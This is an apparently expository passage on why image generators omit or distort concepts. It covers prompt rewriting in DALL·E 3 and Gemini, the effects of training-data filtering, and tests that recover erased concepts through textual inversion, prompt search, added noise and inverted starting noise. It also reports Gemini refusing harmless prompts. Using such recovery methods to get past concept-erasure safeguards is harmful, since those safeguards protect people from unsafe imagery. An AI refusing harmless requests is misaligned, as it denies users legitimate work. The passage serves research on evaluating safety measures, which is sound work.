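The topic had only 20 prompts, and 72% of 20 is not a whole number, so the rates probably count each of the five pictures that Urman and colleagues requested per prompt. If so, the rates rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to.

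The comparison also changes both the language and the subject. The prompts about China were in Chinese, so either could have triggered the refusals. Sending the same political prompts in English would separate the two, but it would not identify the layer, because a refused request returned no revised prompt. The language model may have declined to write one, or a filter may have blocked the request.

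### Where Google's instruction acted in Gemini

Urman and colleagues reproduce a revision in which DALL·E 3's reviser turned the prompt "a family" into a description of a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and a Black, a South Asian and a Middle Eastern child. A reviser can therefore add a range of ethnicities that the user didn't request, and an image model that follows the revised text will draw them.

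Something similar may have happened in Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google paused the image feature after complaints that it misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). A user who asked for a particular historical figure could receive a picture of someone who looked quite different, which is a substitution.

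Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where showing a range was wrong. He added that the model had also become more cautious than intended and had refused harmless prompts. The first fault would explain the substitutions and the second would explain the refusals, so a single change might not have fixed both.

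The word "tuned" doesn't specify which component caused the first fault. Google may have trained its image model, Imagen 2, to vary the people it drew, or instructed Gemini's language model to add that variety to the prompt. Raghavan describes the tuning as part of building the feature and calls the app separate from Google's underlying models. This slightly favours a change outside Imagen 2, but a public apology is weak evidence about technical details.

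Google could have determined whether Gemini's rewriting was the cause by giving Imagen 2 the user's original prompt and, separately, the text that Gemini had passed to it. If only Gemini's text produced images of the wrong people, the rewriting was the cause. If both did, the cause was in Imagen 2 or in code that steered it. Raghavan reports no such comparison.

### Two changes at once in Stable Diffusion 2.0

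Stability AI changed the training data and the text encoder together when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the new encoder was OpenCLIP, and a filter had removed adult content from the training set. Users soon noticed a change in prompts that named Greg Rutkowski, a game artist popular with prompt writers. Adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer gave the expected result. Artnet News quotes one user who complained of "censorship" and removed data.

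Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied that the company had removed artists' work. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he said the switch from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP had changed the results. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, makes the same distinction and attributes the loss of sexual content to data filtering and the weaker rendering of artist styles and celebrities to the way prompts are encoded.

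This explanation is plausible. If the encoder had trained on few captions with Rutkowski's name, it would turn the name into a vector that hardly distinguished him from other artists. The denoiser could then have trained on his pictures and still failed to imitate them when a prompt named him. Mostaque also said that OpenAI's data contained many celebrities and artists, while the data behind OpenCLIP, from the non-profit LAION, did not. On his account, the gap that users suspected was in the encoder's training data, not the denoiser's.

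Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1, which kept OpenCLIP. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledged that the first filter had removed many harmless pictures and sharply reduced the number of people in the data. It loosened the filter, trained the model further on more data, and reported that 2.1 was much better at various art styles.

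| Version | Text encoder | Adult-content filter on training data | Stability AI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | OpenAI's CLIP | None | — |
| 2.0 | OpenCLIP | Strict | Artist prompts changed because of the encoder |
| 2.1 | OpenCLIP | Looser | Better at people and art styles |

The encoder did not change between 2.0 and 2.1, so data or training must have contributed to the improvement in how well the model rendered styles in general. But Stability AI made three changes at once in 2.1 and did not claim that Rutkowski's style had returned. Its statements support the encoder as a cause of the weaker artist prompts but don't establish whether the strict filter made them worse.

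The same problem affects comparisons between the two versions in the steering experiment. Without steering, the classifiers flagged fewer pictures for sexual prompts in version 2.0 than in version 1.4. Data filtering may explain the difference, but the encoder had also changed, which is why Schramowski and colleagues call 2.0 "essentially a different model."

Separating the effect of the encoder from that of the data would require generators trained from scratch that differ only in the encoder or only in the data. Connecting the old encoder to the 2.0 denoiser wouldn't separate them, because that denoiser was trained on OpenCLIP's vectors, and CLIP's vectors for the same words would have a different meaning in it or none at all.

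## Experiments with filtered training data

For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator several times, changing only the training images. In further runs, they changed only the text encoder.

The training pictures came from other image generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney. A classifier called LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures (1.2%) as unsafe, under nine categories that include violence, nudity, weapons and disasters. The researchers removed these pictures from the training data for one model and added duplicates of them for others. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures from the same prompts, and LlavaGuard classified those too.

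| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Unsafe output rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Friedrich and colleagues summarize the pattern with a curve in which p is the unsafe share of the training pictures and q is the unsafe share of the output, both in percent:

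q = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

At p = 1.2 the fraction is one half, so a training set with 1.2% unsafe pictures would already have half the maximum effect. The curve gives 21.9% there, higher than the 20.6% measured for the full-sized set, probably because the fit also includes the two smaller sets with the same unsafe share.

Because of the curve's shape, a filter that misses some unsafe pictures does little to reduce unsafe output. If a filter caught 90% of the unsafe pictures in the training set that contained 9.6%, about 1% would remain, and the curve predicts that 21.5% of output would be unsafe instead of 26.4%. If the same pattern held for umbrellas, a model could still draw them fairly often after a filter had removed 90% of umbrella pictures.

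### Proportion and count

Two of the models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures. For the model whose training set had 7.94 million pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe, compared with 26.2% for the model whose set had 1 million. Since the number of unsafe pictures was the same, the difference must come from their share of the set. When that share stayed at 1.2% and the set shrank from 7.94 million to 1 million, the rate of unsafe output rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

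The share of unsafe pictures matters because a generator learns to reproduce the mixture it trains on. But all the models trained for the same length of time, so the model with the smaller set was trained on each unsafe picture about eight times as often, and this repetition could have caused the increase. To check, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on a set with 0.6% unsafe pictures for twice as long. Its rate rose from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the unsafe share at the normal training length added 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that the increase came from the share rather than repetition, although the evidence is a single run.

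The set of 100,000 pictures is an exception. It contained only 1,200 unsafe pictures, yet the model's rate was significantly higher than with the full set. The researchers suggest that such a small set lacks variety, which makes the model worse overall.

The effect also varied by category. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase in unsafe outputs between the 0% and 1.2% training sets, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Sexual content and nudity tracked the training data most closely, and hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. Friedrich and colleagues think that filtering works best on things with a specific appearance, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends on its context. An umbrella has a specific appearance, so filtering could plausibly make a model much worse at drawing one.

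### Unsafe output without unsafe training pictures

The 16.6% rate in the first row remained after filtering, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe pictures. The researchers therefore added three more classifiers and kept only pictures that all four classified as safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the filtered set but lowered the rate only to 13.6%.

Before this stricter filter, at least two of the three added classifiers had flagged 1.0% of the supposedly clean pictures. Friedrich and colleagues consider that far too little to explain the floor. But in their main experiment, a 1.2% share of unsafe pictures added about four points, so missed pictures could explain the three-point drop from the stricter filter. They are less likely to explain the remaining 13.6%.

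Training on real pictures instead of generated ones did not remove the floor either. A model trained on about 1.5 million filtered pictures from the web had a higher rate, 23.1%.

The researchers conclude that the filtered model can compose unsafe scenes from pictures that are individually safe. Similarly, a model that had seen parasols, awnings and walking sticks but no umbrellas might combine their parts into an umbrella for some seeds, which set the starting noise, but not for others. In a test of 256 prompts with 16 seeds each, the filtered model produced no unsafe pictures for 57% of the prompts, unsafe pictures with only some seeds for 40%, and unsafe pictures with every seed for 2%.

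### Changing the text encoder

A text encoder has its own training data, so filtering the generator's training images doesn't affect what the encoder has learned. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the generator with two other encoders, CLIP and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. The table shows the share of unsafe output.

| Text encoder | Trained with no unsafe pictures | Trained with 1.2% unsafe pictures |
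|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Filtering the pictures lowered unsafe output by 3.4 to 4.1 points with every encoder, which suggests that filtering and the choice of encoder work largely independently. The lowest rate of unsafe output was 9.6%, with SafeCLIP. Ordinary CLIP is the fairest comparison for SafeCLIP because it has the same design, and against it, SafeCLIP's safety training lowered unsafe output by about five points. Switching from T5-Gemma to ordinary CLIP lowered it by another two.

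Small differences between single runs may be chance. The researchers trained the filtered T5-Gemma model with five seeds and tested each version with five more. The 25 results range from 11.4% to 20.1% and average 17.7%. This range is approximate because the published table's first row is identical to its first column, which is probably a copying error. The floors of 14.7% for CLIP and 13.6% for the strictest filter fall within the range, but SafeCLIP's 9.6% is below it. The model trained with 1.2% unsafe pictures averages 21.8%, which is above the range and supports the main effect of filtering.

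Friedrich and colleagues also looked for the floor in one specific part of the encoding. They averaged the encoded versions of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe ones, and took the difference between the averages as an "unsafe direction", d. They then removed that direction from each encoded prompt v before generating a picture:

v_new = v − (v · d)d, where d has length 1

Unsafe output was 15.6% before removing the unsafe direction, 16.8% after removing it, and 15.4% after removing a random direction instead. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so removing the unsafe direction didn't reduce unsafe output.

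The researchers see this as evidence that the floor lies mainly in the denoiser. But the test rules out only one direction in the encoder, which could spread the same information over many. SafeCLIP lowered the floor substantially, so the encoder as a whole clearly matters. Likewise, an investigator who removed one "umbrella direction" from an encoder and saw no change could not rule out the encoder.

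### What the judges and prompts contribute

Two of the four classifiers flagged 9.2% of the filtered model's pictures as unsafe, while LlavaGuard flagged 16.6% of the same pictures and ShieldGemma 19.3%. One of the two with the 9.2% figure is the Stable Diffusion safety filter that blocked Boykis's dolphins. All four gave the filtered model the lowest rate, and their rates increased as the unsafe share of the training data rose to 1.2% and 5%, so the finding that filtering reduces unsafe output doesn't depend on the choice of classifier.

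LlavaGuard also appears to flag pictures that are merely malformed. A quarter of the way through the models' training, it rated 29% to 39% of their pictures unsafe, a higher share than for any finished model. The models are unlikely to have learned more about violence by that stage than by the end of training, so malformed pictures are a better explanation. Friedrich and colleagues report that visual artifacts triggered LlavaGuard in one of their other runs. LlavaGuard's errors could therefore account for part of the floor, and they may have raised the rate for the model trained on only 100,000 pictures.

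The overall rates also depend on the mix of prompts, 90% of which were adversarial. With the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of every model's pictures were unsafe. With the adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the filtered model to 29.2% for the model trained on the most unsafe pictures. If half the prompts had been safe, the overall rates would have been about 10% and 15% instead of 16.6% and 26.4%.

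Someone who tried only everyday prompts would have noticed no difference between these models. To detect data filtering, an investigator has to ask for the thing that the filter may have removed. An umbrella missing from an image whose prompt named one would be much stronger evidence than a lack of umbrellas in rainy scenes whose prompts never mentioned them.

### Concepts that appear after fine-tuning

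Friedrich and colleagues next fine-tuned all their models on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. Unsafe output rose in every model. Among the models trained on about 8 million pictures, the filtered model's rate rose 8.7 points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the others' rates rose 4.4 to 6.0 points. The filtered model remained the safest of this group, but the gap between it and the model with the most unsafe training pictures shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

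The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which raises the measured rate even if the new pictures are harmless. They did not test this explanation directly. When they fine-tuned the SafeCLIP version, its rate rose by a similar 9.4 points, which suggests that the change took place in the denoiser.

The filtered model had no safety training, so fine-tuning could not have undone any. But someone who saw only the rates before and after fine-tuning could easily conclude that it had.

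Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, using the Pokémon character Sprigatito as a harmless stand-in. Their model never drew Sprigatito from prompts alone, but did after brief fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning can add a concept to a model even if filtering has removed every example of it from the training data.

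If the fine-tuning pictures show a concept, the model may have learned it from them, so a concept that reappears after fine-tuning does not prove that the model knew it before. Recovery tests on edited models therefore need a comparison, ideally with a model that never trained on the concept.

Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that a model could already draw a concept if the new pictures leave that concept out. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes a test of FLUX.1 [dev], an open model from Black Forest Labs, with the prompt "a portrait of a person, signed by the artist". At first, 3% of the model's pictures had a signature. After fine-tuning on pictures without any signatures or text, 25% did. The new pictures could not have taught the model to draw signatures, so it must have had the ability already, which is consistent with the signatures it drew before fine-tuning. The result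 doesn't show what had suppressed them. The paper attributes the suppression to alignment, meaning training to follow the developer's preferences, but a preference for clean pictures would have much the same effect as a safety measure.

### How many pictures a concept needs

A concept can also be missing because it was rare in the training data even before filtering. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate a particular face or art style. Its estimates for three models trained on two datasets range from 200 to 600 pictures.

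Suppose a dataset contains 700 pictures by one artist, and a filter for sexual content removes 600 of them because the artist mostly painted nudes. The remaining 100 are below the estimated threshold, so the model may fail to imitate the style even though nobody tried to remove it. If another artist had only 100 pictures before filtering, the model would fail in the same way. Only a count taken before filtering would distinguish the two cases.

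These thresholds may not carry over from one dataset to another. In *No Safe Dose*, 96,000 unsafe pictures had a larger effect in a small dataset than in a large one, so 400 pictures of a face might also have less effect in a larger dataset. In a dataset of 2.32 billion pictures, the size used for Stable Diffusion, they would be one picture in 5.8 million. The two results are compatible, because a face is much more specific than a category such as violence, but they make any fixed threshold doubtful.

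*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often concepts appear in training data with how well models handle them. Its models include versions of Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The relationship is roughly logarithmic:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples produces the same improvement, so going from 100 umbrella pictures to 1,000 would help as much as going from 100,000 to a million. On this account, the model draws a concept steadily worse as examples become scarcer, and it may draw the concept badly long before it stops drawing it at all.

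### Searching an open dataset

If the training data is public, an investigator can count the images that show umbrellas. The easiest way is to search the captions for "umbrella". This search will also count captions about umbrella insurance, and it will miss images whose captions don't mention umbrellas, such as a street scene full of them captioned "Monday morning in Osaka". An image classifier can find those umbrellas, but it also makes mistakes.

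A model trained on many pictures of umbrellas whose captions don't mention them may put umbrellas in rainy scenes and still respond poorly to a request for one. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* therefore counts matches in which the concept appears in both the picture and its text, the combination that teaches a model to draw something when asked.

Image counts depend heavily on which classifier the investigator uses. The four classifiers in *No Safe Dose* flagged 1.2%, 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8% of the same 7.94 million pictures as unsafe. The range was narrower for the web pictures, from 0.9% to 3.4%. Counts of umbrellas should be more consistent because "umbrella" is a much clearer concept than "unsafe", but it would still be worth checking a sample by hand.

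Developers often modify a public dataset before training on it. If an investigator finds 50,000 captioned pictures of umbrellas in the public version, natural rarity is an unlikely cause of the omission, but the developer may have filtered the pictures out. If the investigator finds almost none, rarity is a likely cause. To show that a filter caused the omission, the investigator needs either the filter itself or the list of pictures that remained after filtering.

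### Filtering that also removed women

The bias against generating women that OpenAI tried to reduce in DALL·E 3 had already appeared during its work on DALL·E 2. In 2022, OpenAI reported that models trained on data without violent and sexual images sometimes generated more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data.

The Decoder reports that filtering the training data reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. A bias in the classifiers may have contributed to this difference, in addition to the larger share of women in sexualized pictures.

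In one comparison, the filtered model showed men almost exclusively. The change in overall word counts is too small to explain this. If "man" and "woman" had been equally common, filtering would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%. The unfiltered model already showed men more often, and the filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures relevant to that prompt, which a count over the whole dataset might not show.

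OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which gives some of the remaining pictures more influence during training. In a simple version, each picture of a woman would count about 1.16 times (1/0.86) and each picture of a man about 1.06 times (1/0.94). Reweighting works only if examples remain, so it could not correct for a filter that had removed every picture of an umbrella.

OpenAI could trace this side effect to filtering because it could compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, a comparison outsiders can rarely make.

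### The malformed figures of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, and users quickly found that it drew people badly. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reports that the model consistently produced monsters. People lying on grass became the best-known example. The failure was more a distortion than an omission, but it raised the same question of whether a safety measure had removed something the model needed.

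Many users blamed the removal of adult content from the training data. They argued that a model trained on few images of unclothed bodies can't learn how the parts of a body fit together. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, Justin Maier, founder of the model-sharing site Civitai, also attributed the problem to "safety". The reporter could not confirm this, and Stability AI did not respond to a request for comment.

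Maier had earlier made the same complaint about SDXL, a Stability AI model from 2023. If he was right that SDXL's data had also gone through such a filter, the filter alone does not easily explain why many users considered version 3 a step backward. The newer filter may have been stricter, but neither Maier nor Stability AI published a comparison of the two.

Some users reported better figures when they put adult terms in the negative prompt. The negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so guidance pushes the picture away from what it describes. The improvement might mean that the model still had associations with those terms that were distorting the figures. But unrelated words might have helped just as much, and 404 Media doesn't mention anyone testing this.

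Stability AI confirmed that it had filtered the data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the research paper behind the model, describes removing sexually explicit pictures, pictures with low aesthetic scores, and duplicates. In its July 2024 *License Update*, the company acknowledged quality problems "mainly related to body poses and words that were too rarely seen" in training. "Too rarely seen" could describe the poses as well as the words. The company did not explain there why they were rare, and the cause may have been any of the three filters or the original data.

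Version 3.5 followed in October 2024. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* notes that Stability AI announced it with such a picture. The new Medium model was not yet available, so the picture alone doesn't show that the company had fixed Medium.

Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* describes adding query-key normalization, which keeps a network's attention calculations stable during training, and changing Medium's architecture and training methods. Hanno Basse, the company's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that several "model and dataset choices" made for its 8-billion-parameter model had not suited the smaller Medium. He attributed the way version 3.5 followed prompts to better data selection, better captions and new training methods. Neither account mentions a looser filter for sexual content.

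That leaves several possible causes, including the fine-tuning that Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-3-medium* page describes:

| Possible cause | What Stability AI disclosed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sexual content | Used before training | How many ordinary pictures of people it removed |
| Aesthetic filter and removal of duplicates | Used before training | Whether they made some poses rarer |
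| Rare words or poses | Acknowledged as a problem | Why they were rare |
| Fine-tuning | 30 million aesthetic and 3 million preference pictures | How the model drew people before it |
| Model design and size | Some choices did not suit Medium | Which choices affected bodies |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 can't be used to separate these causes because Stability AI changed the data, architecture and training together. It had similarly changed the filter and the encoder together in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

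*No Safe Dose* offers some evidence against the users' explanation. In that study, filtering did not measurably change average picture quality or how well pictures matched ordinary captions. But the filter removed only 1.2% of the training pictures, and an average over 30,000 captions could hide a failure with one kind of pose. The training pictures also came from other generators, which may already have learned anatomy from less filtered data. A direct test would compare Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with a version trained the same way but without its sexual-content filter.

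## Tests for a concept that remains in a fine-tuned model

A recovery test checks whether a missing concept comes back when a suppressed model is given unusual inputs or context, or when its sampling is changed. But a powerful test may add information about the concept, and then a recovery is weak evidence that the weights retained anything.

Lu and colleagues applied several such tests to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which they had erased ten kinds of object and three art styles. They used seven erasure methods, two of which, RECE and STEREO, were designed to resist recovery. RECE edits the model's weights directly, looks for encoded inputs that still regenerate the concept, and removes those too. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and then fine-tunes the model against them.

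The table shows how often an image classifier recognized the erased object. The last column shows how often it recognized objects that should not have been erased. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Prompt search | Finishing a picture after 5 steps | Finishing a picture after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
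| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

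### Searching for an input

Textual inversion keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vector for one made-up word until the model can use that word to reproduce a set of example pictures. The prompt search is more restricted because it looks for text that brings the concept back. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes methods that adjust vectors directly as searching a larger and more flexible space.

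Textual inversion raised recognition for the UCE model from 4.4% to 71.2%, close to the original model's 78%. This would be expected if UCE had changed the effect of the concept's name but left most of the model's ability to draw the concept in place.

With gradient ascent, recognition stayed at 0.6%, but this method also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. That damage probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the model still drew other objects recognizably about half the time, but it may have made textual inversion less effective. Running textual inversion for an object that nobody had erased would show whether it still works in that model.

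The prompt search did better than textual inversion against gradient ascent and task vectors, despite its smaller search space. But it drew 40 samples per experiment, so extra attempts may account for some of its successes.

### Completing part of a picture

In another test, Lu and colleagues masked the middle of a picture of the concept and had the model fill it in. The mask was 225 pixels wide in a picture 512 pixels wide, or about 19% of the area. The classifier then judged the whole picture, including the 81% the model had been given.

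Recognition was 69.1% with UCE and 61.7% with gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the original model. Gradient ascent resisted nearly every other test, so its high score here probably comes mostly from the visible part of the picture. If an umbrella's rim and handle stick out from under the mask, a classifier may recognize the umbrella regardless of what the model paints in the middle. Classifying the same pictures with the mask left blank would provide a baseline, but Lu and colleagues don't report one.

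Their CLIP scores are more useful because they cover only the masked area:

| Model | CLIP score, ordinary prompt | CLIP score, masked area |
|---|---|---|
| Original | — | 29.5 |
| UCE | 22.4 | 26.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| STEREO | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Gradient ascent showed little sign of recovering the concept, since it scored about the same as it did with ordinary prompts, which almost never produced the concept. UCE's score rose by 4.5 points, but part of that rise could come from the surrounding image, because a model can continue the lines of a church roof without having learned what a church is.

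In a related test, the original model performed the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the picture. After 5 steps the picture still looks mostly like noise, but it may already contain the object's layout. STEREO's recognition rate was 3.2% when the original model did 5 steps and 21.2% when it did 10. Either STEREO's model kept some ability to draw the object that optimised inputs had not revealed, or the five extra steps put enough of the object into the picture for almost any capable model to finish it.

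The gradient ascent model finished only 3.2% of the 10-step pictures recognizably, so these pictures don't make every network that completes them draw the concept. But this model is a poor control because it also draws other things badly. An undamaged model that had never trained on churches might well finish a half-drawn church.

### Adding noise during generation

The noise test gives the model the least information about the concept. Lu and colleagues added random noise at each denoising step, which lets the picture move further from its usual path. The model received no example pictures and no optimised word, so if a real umbrella appeared, the model must still have been able to draw one.

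The rates are harder to interpret than the existence of a recovery. Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures for each prompt, with different amounts of noise, and kept the one that CLIP scored closest to the concept. Suppose a model draws the concept in 1% of ordinary pictures. The chance that at least one of 24 independent pictures shows it is

1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21%

ESD-u's rate rose from an ordinary 1.0% to 27.7% in the noise test, but that test kept the best of 24 pictures, so repeated attempts could explain much of the increase. A fair comparison would also keep the best of 24 pictures made without extra noise.

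The sampler, the procedure that carries out the denoising steps, also affects the results. The standard sampler in these experiments adds no noise after the start. When Lu and colleagues switched to a common sampler that does add some, recognition was 13.0% with ESD-u, 16.9% with UCE and 20.4% with ESD-x. Their own method, which adds more noise, raised these figures by 5 to 15 percentage points. An investigator who changes the sampler between tests could therefore mistake its effect for a difference between models.

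No single test found every case where the concept could be recovered. For one prompt asking for a church, textual inversion and the prompt search failed, but the noise test succeeded with the same starting noise. Textual inversion was the strongest test overall, but Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

### Whether a test can supply what it finds

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, apply a version of textual inversion to video generators. They argue that because the weights stay frozen, any recovered concept must come from information already in them. This does not quite follow, because the search computes the new word's vector from examples of the concept, so the vector also carries information about it. Textual inversion was originally a way to give a frozen model a new concept from a user's pictures.

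A model trained without images of umbrellas might still have learned to draw cloth domes, thin ribs and curved handles. If the search found a vector that combined them, the model could draw something that a classifier would label as an umbrella, even though the instruction to combine them came from the test rather than the model's weights.

The best control would be a model that never trained on the concept, but Lu and colleagues don't report running their tests on one. Pham, Marshall and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). First, they ran textual inversion on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, both for concepts well represented in its training data and for concepts probably absent from it. Second, they trained two small models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and left one digit out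 of the second model's training data. In both cases, textual inversion worked significantly worse on the concepts that were poorly represented or missing.

These controls support the use of textual inversion, but they don't provide a baseline for Lu and colleagues' percentages. Handwritten digits are much simpler than churches, and a model that does "significantly worse" may still succeed sometimes. If a model that had never seen the ten objects scored 5%, UCE's 71.2% would still be strong evidence of residual knowledge, but the 6% for STEREO and task vectors would be almost no evidence of it.

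Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, compared the original model's internal activity for matched prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a dog in the same scene. They added part of the difference to the erased model's activity while it generated a picture. They used a random pattern of matched size as a control, to check whether any disturbance of the model would bring the concept back. They tested only prompts and seeds for which the original model drew the concept and the erased model did not.

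After UCE, the pattern for "bicycle" restored bicycles in 100% of pictures and the pattern for "cat" restored cats in 76%, while the random patterns restored neither. Pikachu didn't return at all after UCE, and returned in at most 25% of pictures after any of the six erasure methods. These rates are somewhat inflated because each is the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene. Some pictures counted as recoveries showed only the concept's texture or parts of it.

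The comparison with random patterns makes it unlikely that disturbance alone caused the recoveries. It doesn't show whether the bicycle came from the erased model or from the pattern taken from the original. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have built the concept from the information they supplied. They also warn that a failed recovery is evidence only about the pattern and strength they tested. Pikachu may therefore remain in the weights even though this intervention didn't recover it.

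### How likely the recovered starting noise is

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for starting noise instead of a word. They ran the denoising process backwards on a picture of the erased concept to find noise from which the model would reproduce that picture after erasure. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and garbage trucks.

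Finding such noise is not enough, because a model may reproduce almost any picture if someone chooses the noise carefully. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measure how typical the noise is. Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from n = 16,384 random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a particular set of numbers z, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

NLL(z) = (n/2) log(2π) + ‖z‖²/2

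For random noise, ‖z‖² is close to n, which gives an average NLL of about 23,248 with a standard deviation of about 91. Noise with an NLL far above that range would almost never occur in normal use, and noise with an NLL far below it is also atypical. For example, all-zero noise has the lowest possible NLL, but the model produces a poor picture from it.

Even ordinary photographs don't map back to perfectly typical noise, so Rusanovsky and colleagues use a ratio:

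relative distance = (distance from random noise for the erased concept) / (distance from random noise for ordinary photographs)

Both distances come from the distributions of NLL values. A ratio of 1 means the noise behind pictures of the erased concept is about as typical as the noise behind everyday photographs. Successful erasure should produce a high ratio. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many erased models had ratios similar to the original model's. The reconstructions were also fairly accurate. Their average quality was at least 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of at most about 6% of the brightness range.

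This test gives the model far more information than textual inversion does. One word's vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 768 numbers and has to work for many pictures. The starting noise contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, and Rusanovsky and colleagues find new noise for each picture. Much of the information about the church could therefore come from the noise instead of the model's weights.

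They partly checked this by cutting a church picture into small patches and shuffling them. The erased model reproduced the shuffled picture much less accurately, at 15 decibels, and the noise was less typical, with an NLL of 23,890 compared with 23,050 for the intact church. The higher figure is about seven standard deviations above the average for random noise. The test can therefore distinguish a church from a shuffled one. But a shuffled picture looks like nothing in the training data, and an unfamiliar object in an ordinary photograph would be much easier to reproduce.

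Rusanovsky and colleagues mainly compared the erased models with the original Stable Diffusion, which had trained on the concepts, rather than with a model that had never trained on them. They also define memory broadly, as the ability to generate a picture, whether it comes from training examples or generalization. By that definition, a model could "remember" a church even if its training data never contained one. The result is evidence that erased models can produce these pictures, but it doesn't identify where the ability came from.

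### How hard a model has to be pushed

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures the smallest push during denoising that makes a frozen model draw the concept. Two separate image-recognition models have to agree that the concept has appeared. In theory, the minimum push equals

−log P(concept)

where P is the probability that the model draws the concept without any push. The 0.17% rate in the earlier umbrella example would give 6.4, and a model that drew umbrellas half the time would give 0.7.

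The measured values are much larger than the theory predicts. UCE's value for gas pumps was 286, which would imply a probability of about 1 in 10¹²⁴ that a picture contains a gas pump, yet 26% of its ordinary pictures contained one. When Zhu allowed the search more computation, the value fell to 152. Zhu therefore relies only on the order of the values.

This ranking agrees well with the results of ordinary sampling. Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each model and used different detectors to count how many showed the concept. In all 18 comparisons between two methods applied to the same concept, the concept appeared less often with the method that required the harder push. The measure is most useful when ordinary sampling finds nothing, as with golf balls after RECE.

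Runtime steering with Safe Latent Diffusion needed almost no push, averaging 4.2, compared with 145.9 for UCE and 257.6 for ESD. That fits a method that leaves the weights unchanged. But a weak weight edit could also produce a low value, and a model that never learned the concept would presumably have a high value, just like a model from which the concept was thoroughly removed.

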